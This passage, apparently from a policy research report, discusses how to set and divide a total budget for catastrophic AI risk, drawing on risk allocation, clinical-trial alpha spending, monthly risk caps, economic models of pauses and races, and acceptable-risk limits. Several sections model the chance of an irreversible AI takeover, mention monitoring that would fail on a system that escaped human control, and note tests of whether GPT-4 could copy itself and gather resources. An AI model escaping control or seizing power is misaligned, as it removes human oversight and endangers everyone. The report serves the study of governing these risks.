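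They explain the division of risk with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of crashing during a race. The driver should pass close to the wall at a corner, where a little risk saves a lot of time, and stay well away from it on the straight. Their algorithm starts by giving every moment an equal share of the risk and plans the best path within those shares. It then moves some of the unused risk to the moments that use their full share, and plans again. The path never gets worse from one round to the next, but the final path may not be the best possible.

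Reallocating risk can bring a considerable gain. In a simulation in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the true risk was far below the allocated risk under equal shares but nearly matched it after reallocation. However, a route planner knows the length of the mission and can revise the whole path before the vehicle leaves. A council doesn't know how many steps there will be, and it can only move unused risk to steps it has not yet taken.

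### Alpha spending in clinical trials

Clinical trials offer a way to divide a total without fixing the number of decisions. Doctors review a trial's results several times so they can stop early if the treatment clearly works. Each review is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If the treatment does nothing and doctors apply the usual 5 percent test at each of five evenly spaced reviews, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent.

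Early solutions required a fixed schedule of reviews. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the problems this caused in a trial of the heart drug propranolol with 3,837 patients. The trial's board planned seven reviews but stopped the trial after the sixth, almost a year early. The method assumed that equal amounts of new data would arrive between reviews, but the board met on calendar dates, so the amounts differed. It was also unclear what the board should have done if it had wanted an extra review.

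Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this with *alpha spending*, where alpha is the permitted chance of a false positive. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a curve that sets how much of the total alpha they may use by the time any given fraction of the data is in. At each review, they can use the amount by which that limit has risen since the last review. An extra review divides the same total into smaller parts, so nobody has to know the number of reviews in advance.

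Lan and DeMets compare three curves. For a total of 5 percent, the cautious curve releases less than 0.6 percentage points by the halfway point, the even curve releases 2.5, and the fast curve releases about 3.1.

A council could draw such a curve over the range of compute. On the illustrative ladder from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, an even curve with a total of 1 percent releases 0.25 percent for each tenfold increase and 0.075 percent for each doubling, however many gates there are. By 10^28 FLOP, the cautious shape would have released less than 0.12 percent and the fast shape 0.62 percent. The cautious shape seems better if most of the danger lies near the top, because it saves most of the budget for later steps. It requires the parties to name the top of the range, just as a trial's planners must estimate how much data they will collect in total.

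Someone could also game a trial's schedule by timing the reviews to suit the results. According to DeMets and Lan, this could at worst double the false-positive rate, although the effect is small with the usual curves. A developer could similarly ask for a gate decision whenever its latest test results looked good.

The reviews in a trial overlap, because each includes all the earlier data, so statisticians can set a higher threshold at each review than Boole's inequality would allow. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives a method that uses a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each of five reviews for a total of 5 percent, even though the five thresholds add up to 8 percent. Failures on a compute ladder may also overlap, but a council has no comparable way to calculate by how much, so it should use shares that add up to B.

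The analogy breaks down because later trials can correct a mistaken finding that a drug works, but nobody can correct a catastrophe. A statistician can also calculate the false-positive rate from the trial's design, while a council has to estimate the risk of each step. A spending curve would therefore give the council a schedule of limits without any assurance that the true risks stay within them.

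### Why success should not earn more risk

In *Alpha-Investing* (2008), Foster and Stine extend the idea to a series of tests with no planned end. A researcher using their method, alpha investing, starts with an allowance for error. Tests that find nothing reduce it, and each discovery increases it. A researcher who keeps making discoveries can therefore keep testing indefinitely.

Alpha investing can do this because it controls a different quantity. Alpha spending limits the chance of making even one false discovery, while alpha investing limits the expected number of false discoveries as a proportion of the expected number of all discoveries. Science can still make progress if 5 percent of its discoveries are false, but if 5 percent of the steps in a compute escalation were catastrophic, a catastrophe would soon occur.

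If a council restored the risk allowance used by every safe step, it would again be ignoring survived risks, and the total risk would have no limit. Developers could also take several easy steps to build up allowance for a dangerous one. Statisticians call this *piggybacking*. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) explains that a run of early discoveries can allow lax tests later and cause a burst of errors.

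The opposite problem is *alpha-death*, in which a long run of tests without discoveries uses up nearly the whole fund. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes a remedy that gives old tests less weight over time and lets the researcher stop testing until the fund recovers. A council that did this would regain its allowance just by waiting, as a launch range does each year.

### Several developers, one total

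If five developers each climb the same 14 steps, the council has to approve 70 training runs, and dividing a total risk of 1 percent equally among them allows only 0.014 percent per run. The parties could let developers draw on a common pool of risk, but that would reward whoever trained first. They could instead assign quotas, as space agencies once did for Mars, but the parties would then have to guess who would be developing AI years later.

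A market could also divide the total. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2009), Ono and Williams imagine two drones fighting a forest fire, one dropping water and the other observing. The mission fails if either is lost. Both work better at low altitude, but the water drone gains more from flying low. A computer announces a price for risk, and each drone calculates how much it would buy. The computer raises the price if their combined demand exceeds the permitted total and lowers it if demand falls short. At the final price, the marginal cost of cutting risk is the same for both drones, which is the cost-minimising rule again.

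Unlike the drones, which share a mission, AI developers are rivals, so each would bid according to its own expected profit. The richest could buy most of the allowance, and the people who would suffer in a catastrophe would have no say in the price. A market could still help move allowance between developers, but the council would need to set the total, check every estimate itself and limit how much risk any one training run could carry.

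### CENTRY's risk budget

Developers' safety frameworks offer little guidance on dividing a total. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers mostly decide separately whether to accept each kind of risk, and their criteria for accepting the combined risk are often absent or implicit.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose an explicit risk budget, but for a single AI system that is already in use. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. They divide the total among the system's training data, its hardware and the model itself. Software monitors the system's inputs and outputs, estimates the risk from each of the three, and intervenes when one gets too high. For example, it might limit the system's computing power or require human approval for some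 actions.

Their main guarantee covers a fixed number of future moments, T. The chance that any of the three risks exceeds its limit at any of those moments stays below a chosen figure, δ, as long as the shares of δ given to each risk at each moment add up to δ. An equal division makes each share δ/(3T), which is 1 in 30,000 when δ is 1 percent and T is 100. Equal division requires a known number of moments.

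CENTRY's budget is closer to a limit on state risk than on step risk, because it applies to moments in one system's operation, not to increases in training compute. Its δ is the chance of exceeding a limit on expected harm, not the chance of catastrophe. The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates and effective interventions, and interventions would fail on a system that had escaped human control. Banerjee and Raju caution that good average compliance does not guarantee safety at every moment.

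They subtract the possible error in a risk estimate from the step's share, then compare the estimate with what remains, a method that would suit a compute ladder well. If a council's estimates might be too low by 0.05 percentage points, an equal share of 0.071 percent would leave room for an estimated risk of only 0.021 percent. Under the rule 6B/(π²k²), the tenth gate's share of 0.006 percent is smaller than the possible error, so the council could not approve the step. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin, though Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

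### Keeping the ledger

A council could record all of this in one ledger. In the invented example below, the total is 1 percent and an even spending curve allows 0.075 percent per doubling.

| Entry | Added | Total used |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A trains a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Developer B trains a model at the same scale | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| Developer A trains a model at 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.06% | 0.13% |
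| The three models stay in use for a year | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| Evaluators find a flaw in a test they used for all three training runs, and double those estimates | 0.13% | 0.28% |

Before the last entry, the developers had used exactly what the curve had released after two doublings. With the correction, they have used much more than that, and 0.72 percent is left for the rest of the ladder. A paper on a coronavirus treatment trial, *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses*, deals with a similar case, in which the permitted total changes partway through. Its formula leaves the alpha already spent unchanged and rescales only the remainder. If the council did the same, the allowance per doubling would fall from 0.075 percent to about 0.064 percent.

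Evaluators might later find that a past step was safer than they had thought, and they should use that finding when they estimate the risk of the next step. But if the council also added the difference back to the remaining allowance, it could use the same allowance twice. If it adds upward corrections and never restores any allowance, the risks it accepted at the gates can't add up to more than B.

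Unused allowance is different, because the council never accepted that risk. If a step has a share of 0.075 percent and an estimated risk of 0.04 percent, the other 0.035 percent can safely go to later steps. If it expired instead, developers would have no reason to make a step safer than its share required. But it would be dangerous to let a developer accumulate unused allowance without limit, since ten such remainders would permit a single step with a risk of 0.35 percent. A ceiling on the risk of each step would prevent that. The council should also make its own risk estimates, because a developer could keep more allowance for later steps by reporting a low risk.

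When the budget runs out, the council has to refuse further steps unless the parties openly agree to a higher total. Developers will expect this and may rush to use what remains, so the council might reserve the last part of the budget for steps that clearly reduce risk, such as training a model to improve defences.

The ledger would keep growing even if the council refused new steps, because existing models would still carry state risk. If they add 0.14 percent a year, as in the earlier fourteen-step example, a council with 0.01 percent left would exceed its total in less than a month. To stay within the total, it would need to have reserved part of it for those years or have the power to withdraw models already in use.

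## Can a cap on monthly risk be kept under a deadline?

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier AI company may take in a month. This would limit how fast risk accumulates, rather than setting a fixed total for a whole ladder. The proposal has a deadline because it covers only American companies, and the United States could keep development slow only until Chinese companies were about to catch up.

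### One percent a month

The cap is the last and most demanding of four options. The government could first pause all improvement of frontier models. It could then require companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on customers and on published safety research (70 and 25 percent in the example), or let them automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The group treats these three measures as proxies for lowering risk and would prefer to end with a direct limit for each company, such as "less than 1% existential risk per month."

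Outside assessors would work inside each company with an employee's access and forecast its risk for a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company near its limit could slow down, withdraw a model that misbehaved, pay for closer monitoring, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read.

The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example. Suppose it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The group guesses that its regime could cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, this is roughly 1 percent per company per month. That is about right if the period still lasts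 18 months (0.94 percent), but the average is only 0.57 percent if the regime stretches the period to 30 months. The early months would probably be safer than the late ones, so the group would set the cap above the average.

Even at 1 percent, the cap permits a great deal of risk.

| Time spent at the limit | Cumulative risk, one company | Cumulative risk, three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% |
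| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 30 months | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| 60 months | 45.3% | 83.6% |

With three companies at the limit, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 23 months.

The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a single failure condition on an airliner. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times that limit. Yet the group thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely hard to achieve, because AI research would be changing so quickly. It also worries that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe, that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, and that a monthly limit gives companies little reason to fund long-run alignment research. The scheme also needs assessors who can estimate such risks, and the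 existing outside reports on AI companies contain no probabilities.

### Counting by the month or by the step

A monthly cap and a per-step cap give developers different reasons to hurry or wait. Suppose a training run carries a one-time risk of 3 percent, however long it takes. Under a cap of 1 percent a month, the developer could comply by spreading the run over a little more than three months, without lowering the total risk. A per-step cap of 1 percent would block the run until the developer made it safer.

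Suppose the finished models carry a state risk of 0.2 percent a month. The monthly cap allows this indefinitely, although the risk adds up to 4.7 percent over two years. A gate that counts only the training run leaves out this risk, so waiting appears to add none. If the gate also counts the state risk that will accrue before the next step, the developer has a reason to take that step quickly, perhaps before evaluators are ready.

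### How long a ceiling takes

Gan, an economist, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a government could promise a monthly ceiling and a limit on delay together. His model covers the same 18-month period. Capability, F, rises from 0 at automated coding to 1 at AI that dominates top experts. Compute doubles every six months, and a developer divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate is

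λ = (h(F) + k(F) × v) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger from models of capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger from each unit of capability gained, and v is how fast capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards at the current and every later level of capability. During a pause v is zero, so only the state hazard remains, and it falls as researchers learn more about safety.

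The government promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling, c, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The second promise covers every level because a rival could overtake at any of them. It limits the whole period to 30 months.

The ceiling has a minimum price in time. Step hazard can't be negative, so the hazard of the final models is at least h(1) × e^(−S). To bring that below c, the developer needs

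S ≥ ln(h(1)/c)

If safety knowledge can grow by at most g a month, with every chip working on safety, the developer must spend at least

T ≥ ln(h(1)/c) / g

months. Pausing or reordering the research can't shorten this.

Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final models would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, and a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety, so reaching the cap takes 17.2 months.

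This fits within 30 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, no policy can meet both the risk cap and the deadline. The true threshold is higher, because the 57 percent figure assumes that the developer puts every chip into safety, which would leave none for building the final models.

### Learn, then replay

Gan also proposes a policy, *learn-then-replay*, under which the developer can keep both promises. For 12 months the developer puts all its compute into safety research, and its models get no more capable. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. It reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

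Learn-then-replay needs more safety knowledge than the minimum because the developer reaches the final level at full pace. Step hazard then equals state hazard, so safety research has to halve the total once more. The policy therefore works only if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor proves that none exists.

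At the policy's *productivity bound* of 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. It is 2 percent at the assumed productivity, and 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario.

This leaves customers without any service for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The figure is that low only because compute keeps doubling, so most of the five-year value comes late. Customers get nothing in the first two years, and it is hard to see how a private company would survive that without public money.

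If a government could rule out any productivity below the assumed figure, it would have an option that takes less value from customers. The developer would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers would lose 52 percent of the value over two years and 4.1 percent over five, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

### One ceiling, very different totals

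The ceiling alone guarantees much less than this. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than developing at full speed. Learn-then-replay does far better because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period. A developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and then just enough to stay there, faces a 65 percent chance of catastrophe.

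Gan compares this use of the ceiling with the other pacing options, with each adjusted to cause a one-year delay. In the table, the risk at full speed is 75 percent under every assumption about safety research.

| Rule | As productive as assumed | Half as productive | Productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Pause, with the freed compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 20% |
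| Monthly ceiling, met by slowing down | 65% | 96% | 10% |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 81% | 56% |

The ceiling does badly in the first two cases because it slows developers only late in the period, when existing models are already dangerous and every extra month adds a lot of state risk. Minimum shares of compute slow progress from the start, and what researchers learn early makes every later model safer.

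AI Futures Project favours the risk cap for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that under fixed compute shares, most of the extra time comes while models are weaker, and that time gained later is more valuable because smarter AIs could help with alignment and governance. The last column supports this view, since the cap beats the minimum shares when safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. If research doesn't become much more productive, a government that waits for the monthly risk to reach its cap may have waited too long.

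### Judgments, not measurements

None of these percentages was measured. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the three companies and the year of permitted delay from AI Futures Project's worked example. He assumed that the danger is concentrated at high capability and that state and step hazard are equal at full speed. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, but nobody has observed such a rate.

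He also reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The two productivity bounds stayed at 57 and 69 percent, but he had also lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk, to 0.0018 a month in the 5 percent case. Under the original ceiling of 0.0492, the developer in that case could have gone at full speed throughout, because the hazard would have peaked at about 0.044. The same monthly cap can therefore require more than a year of safety research or none, depending on how dangerous the technology is.

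Lengthening the full-speed period to 36 months lowers the bounds to 50 and 59 percent. Customers would then have to wait 48 months under learn-then-replay.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A government might prefer not to commit to fixed numbers while it knows so little. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who faces a firm that may know more about a technology and care less about its harms. The regulator and the firm can both learn by doing, since larger systems reveal new dangers, and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because the firm can't undo an increase in scale, and waiting delays the benefits.

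They find that the best policy is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if it ran the firm itself with its own information. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and the firm may go slower. No other policy, including a tax, gives a better worst-case result across what the firm might know and prefer. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this best worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon for a better one.

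This is a good argument for a compute ladder whose cap depends on evaluations rather than on a schedule the parties fix in advance. It doesn't supply a risk limit, though. The regulator in the model weighs expected future benefits against expected future harms, so it would have no use for a budget that counts risks already survived. The model also has only one firm, and competition is much of the reason for having a deadline.

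### When companies race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers. Each gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. They finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

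If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk is 47 percent. That rule cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and leaves safety research at 5 percent. The minimum compute shares in the table above allow the same capability research but raise safety research to 25 percent, and the risk falls to 16 percent. In these models, a year of delay reduces risk much more when developers use it for safety research.

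If one developer almost stops capability research, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is only about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model.

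Some ways of reducing risk need no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving compute from customers to safety research while capability research continues as before. If customers give up services worth about two months of the 18-month period, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version with less initial danger. A government could require this without letting a rival gain ground.

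### How much delay would rivals allow?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing AI development in a September 2026 essay. By Gan's account, he thinks that slowing capability gains without halting them could give a year or two more for alignment, testing and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. He also thinks that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. If safety research were twice as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum time under the ceiling would fall from 17.2 to 8.6 months, which is shorter than a one-year delay.

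AI Futures Project also thinks that a year would help, but it doubts that the United States could get much more alone. It puts the American lead at four to eight months. If American companies halted, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another of Gan's papers, models this copying as slowing while the gap closes. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the longest safe American pause from 12 to about 15 months and, with pauses of those lengths, lower the global risk from 29 to 18 percent. Better security could therefore be one of the cheaper ways to gain time.

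A monthly risk ceiling on one country can also backfire. If the rival is racing, the ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's models alone from 75 to 65 percent but raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down near the top of the capability range, where the rival catches up, so both countries spend longer with very dangerous systems.

In Gan's formula, every tenfold cut in the monthly risk ceiling adds almost ten months in which all compute goes to safety research. A ceiling of one in a million a month would need at least 63 months, even if researchers kept learning at the same rate. The deadline allows only 30 months, which is too short to reach a ceiling below about 0.24 percent a month.

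AI Futures Project looks to an international agreement for that kind of delay, which it thinks could last years and perhaps decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the global risk if both countries pause capability research and continue safety research.

| Length of the mutual pause | Global risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |

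A 12-month mutual pause is hardly better than a 12-month American one, which leaves a 29 percent risk, though a mutual pause can last longer. But the low risk figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, for example by using its AI to block a catastrophe elsewhere. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

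The agreement also has to last, which is difficult because compute keeps growing during the pause and a country that cheats later can catch up faster. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's level in secret. After two years of pause it would need less than six, leaving the leader less time to detect the cheating and respond. Both countries would have to spend more on monitoring, until the cost exceeded what they gain from cooperating. In the main example this happens after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement can last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the countries never agree to pause.

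These dates depend on invented national payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how long a real treaty would last. The five-year pause in Plan A would still need either much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes or a halt to compute growth. The halt, which Forethought prefers for other reasons, would stop secret projects from getting faster, but it would also remove the spare compute that makes learn-then-replay work so well.

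## How much total risk would be acceptable, and who says so?

A council can divide a risk budget only after someone has chosen the total. Physicists, economists and philosophers have proposed or implied limits on extinction-level risks that range from less than one in a trillion to 97 percent. They disagree mostly about whether to count AI's benefits, the people who will die anyway if progress is slow, the people not yet born, and the dangers of halting progress.

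### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic explosion might start a chain reaction that burned the atmosphere or the oceans. Three of them studied the question and gave convincing physical reasons why it would not.

The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 on a conversation about the decision with the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) recounts her report that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

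Kent doubts that anyone calculated such a figure, since the physicists' report contains no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the theory, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the story, and infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the limit in wartime, though he might have accepted less risk in peacetime.

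The physicists still called further work "highly desirable" in their written report, which is dated 1946, the year after the first test. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) notes this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* and compares the report to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In that report, OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also asked for more research, but it released the model anyway.

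### The collider dispute

In 1999, journalists asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth. Physicists looked most closely at the *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that might fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. They had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence from similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in nature. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably not have lasted 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see more stars explode.

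One group calculated from such observations that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was at most 1 in 50 million. It added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, which would carry a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth if the risk of each were at that limit. The other group described limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

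Kent's main argument is that a limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of killing everyone was too high to justify the collider experiment by itself. Multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, that limit gives 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. On standard assumptions about risk aversion, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called multiplying the risk by the population "absurd".

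The collider's defenders had a better reply, which was that their figures were the highest risks the observations could not rule out, and the true risk may well have been zero. One group eventually relied on theory alone, which Kent concedes may be defensible, though the laboratory had first made a different argument to the public. AI developers have no comparable theory that would let them conclude the risk of catastrophe is zero.

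### Matching other technologies

Kent also derives a limit from British policy on nuclear waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed group until it fell below 1 in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. If the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that kills everyone is about 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) a year.

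Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and critic of the race to build more powerful AI, makes a looser comparison. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes 1 in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He concludes that the limit for the chance of extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

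Russell's starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the American target for damage to a reactor core, and closer to what manufacturers predict for new designs. If he had started from the American target and made the same adjustment for extinction, the limit would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. On the other hand, he makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. Kent's proportional scaling gives a limit at least a million times lower than Russell's.

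Limits in other industries vary widely too. American bridge designers aim for about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year life. An international guideline for drug makers accepts a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of cancer from certain impurities. These limits apply to one bridge or one patient, so someone has to decide how to scale them up to everyone. But they support the point in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

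This approach's main weakness is that it leaves out AI's possible benefits. Kent partly accepts this criticism. He says large benefits could justify a larger risk, but then nobody should call the risk negligible. He also answers the complaint that such strict limits would stop all progress, arguing that the collider's physicists could almost certainly have tightened their bounds on the risk by doing more theoretical work first, and perhaps by running cautious preliminary experiments.

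### Weighing growth against extinction

Economists try to measure the benefits and the danger in the same units. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g each year and has a probability δ of killing everyone each year. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI adds 10 percent to consumption (g) and carries a 1 percent risk (δ), the risk from another year of use is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, so v rises. They should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ, which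 is 10 in this example.

How soon that happens depends on the *curvature of utility* (γ), or how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling.

| Curvature, γ | Consumption when society should stop | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
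|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the first year's loss is 12 percent of consumption and its gain is 10 percent, so society should never start, whichever of these curvatures is right. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up".

His second model avoids having to assume a risk. Society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces all the danger immediately. The highest acceptable risk is

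δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Suppose γ is 2, and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. A person's well-being in any year is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. Total well-being over the future, with later years discounted, is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

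| Curvature, γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely changes the answer because well-being is already near its ceiling. Longer lives change it much more. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years are worth nearly as much as the first 100.

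Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare a future in which AI runs a fast-growing economy for humanity's benefit with others in which it causes extinction, at once or later. With realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might refuse to build the technology if the danger could not be eliminated. They can reverse this result only by allowing well-being to rise without limit.

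These models extrapolate a long way. Economists usually estimate the value of life from people's choices about small risks to themselves, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Those choices may reveal little about the risks people would accept for everyone at once. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse.

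He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, added a pause to the model. In 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in cases where the original had not shown this.

### Counting only people alive today

Longer lives are central to Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality. Almost everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves dramatically. His analysis is *person-affecting*, meaning it considers only effects on people who already exist.

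In the simplest version, these people should accept a probability of catastrophe P if it leaves them with more expected years of life:

P < 1 − (years left without superintelligence / years left with it)

If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would give them 1,400, they should accept a risk of up to 97 percent. The limit falls to 50 percent if it would give them 80 years, and to 9 percent if it would give them 44. Bostrom's fuller models account for safety progress, quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

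The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people today so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that P can stand for the expected share of people who die, so his simple model gives the two choices the same value. Most people would find such a mass killing monstrous. On his blog, Häggström calls the case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom cautions in the forum version of the paper that he has left out other important considerations, including the risk to humanity's long-term future.

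The 97 percent figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with never having it, but a compute ladder also lets the parties wait. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them, a year's delay would forfeit roughly that share of the possible benefit. So even on Bostrom's person-affecting view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause for safety research is assumed to lower the risk by 35 points.

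### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. On that basis, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive count. Kent makes a similar calculation and tightens his limit from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^22 a year.

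In Jones's model, placing more weight on the future also lowers the acceptable risk, provided AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when he reduces the discount rate. It approaches zero as he removes discounting, because the value of infinite wealth is limited in this model while the value of an undiscounted future is not.

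But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in discounting raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because every future generation would live longer too. This limit again assumes that the alternative to building AI now is never building it. If scientists would eventually find another way to double lifespans, or could build the same AI more safely twenty years later, only the generations born in the meantime would miss the benefit, which is a much weaker reason to risk all later generations.

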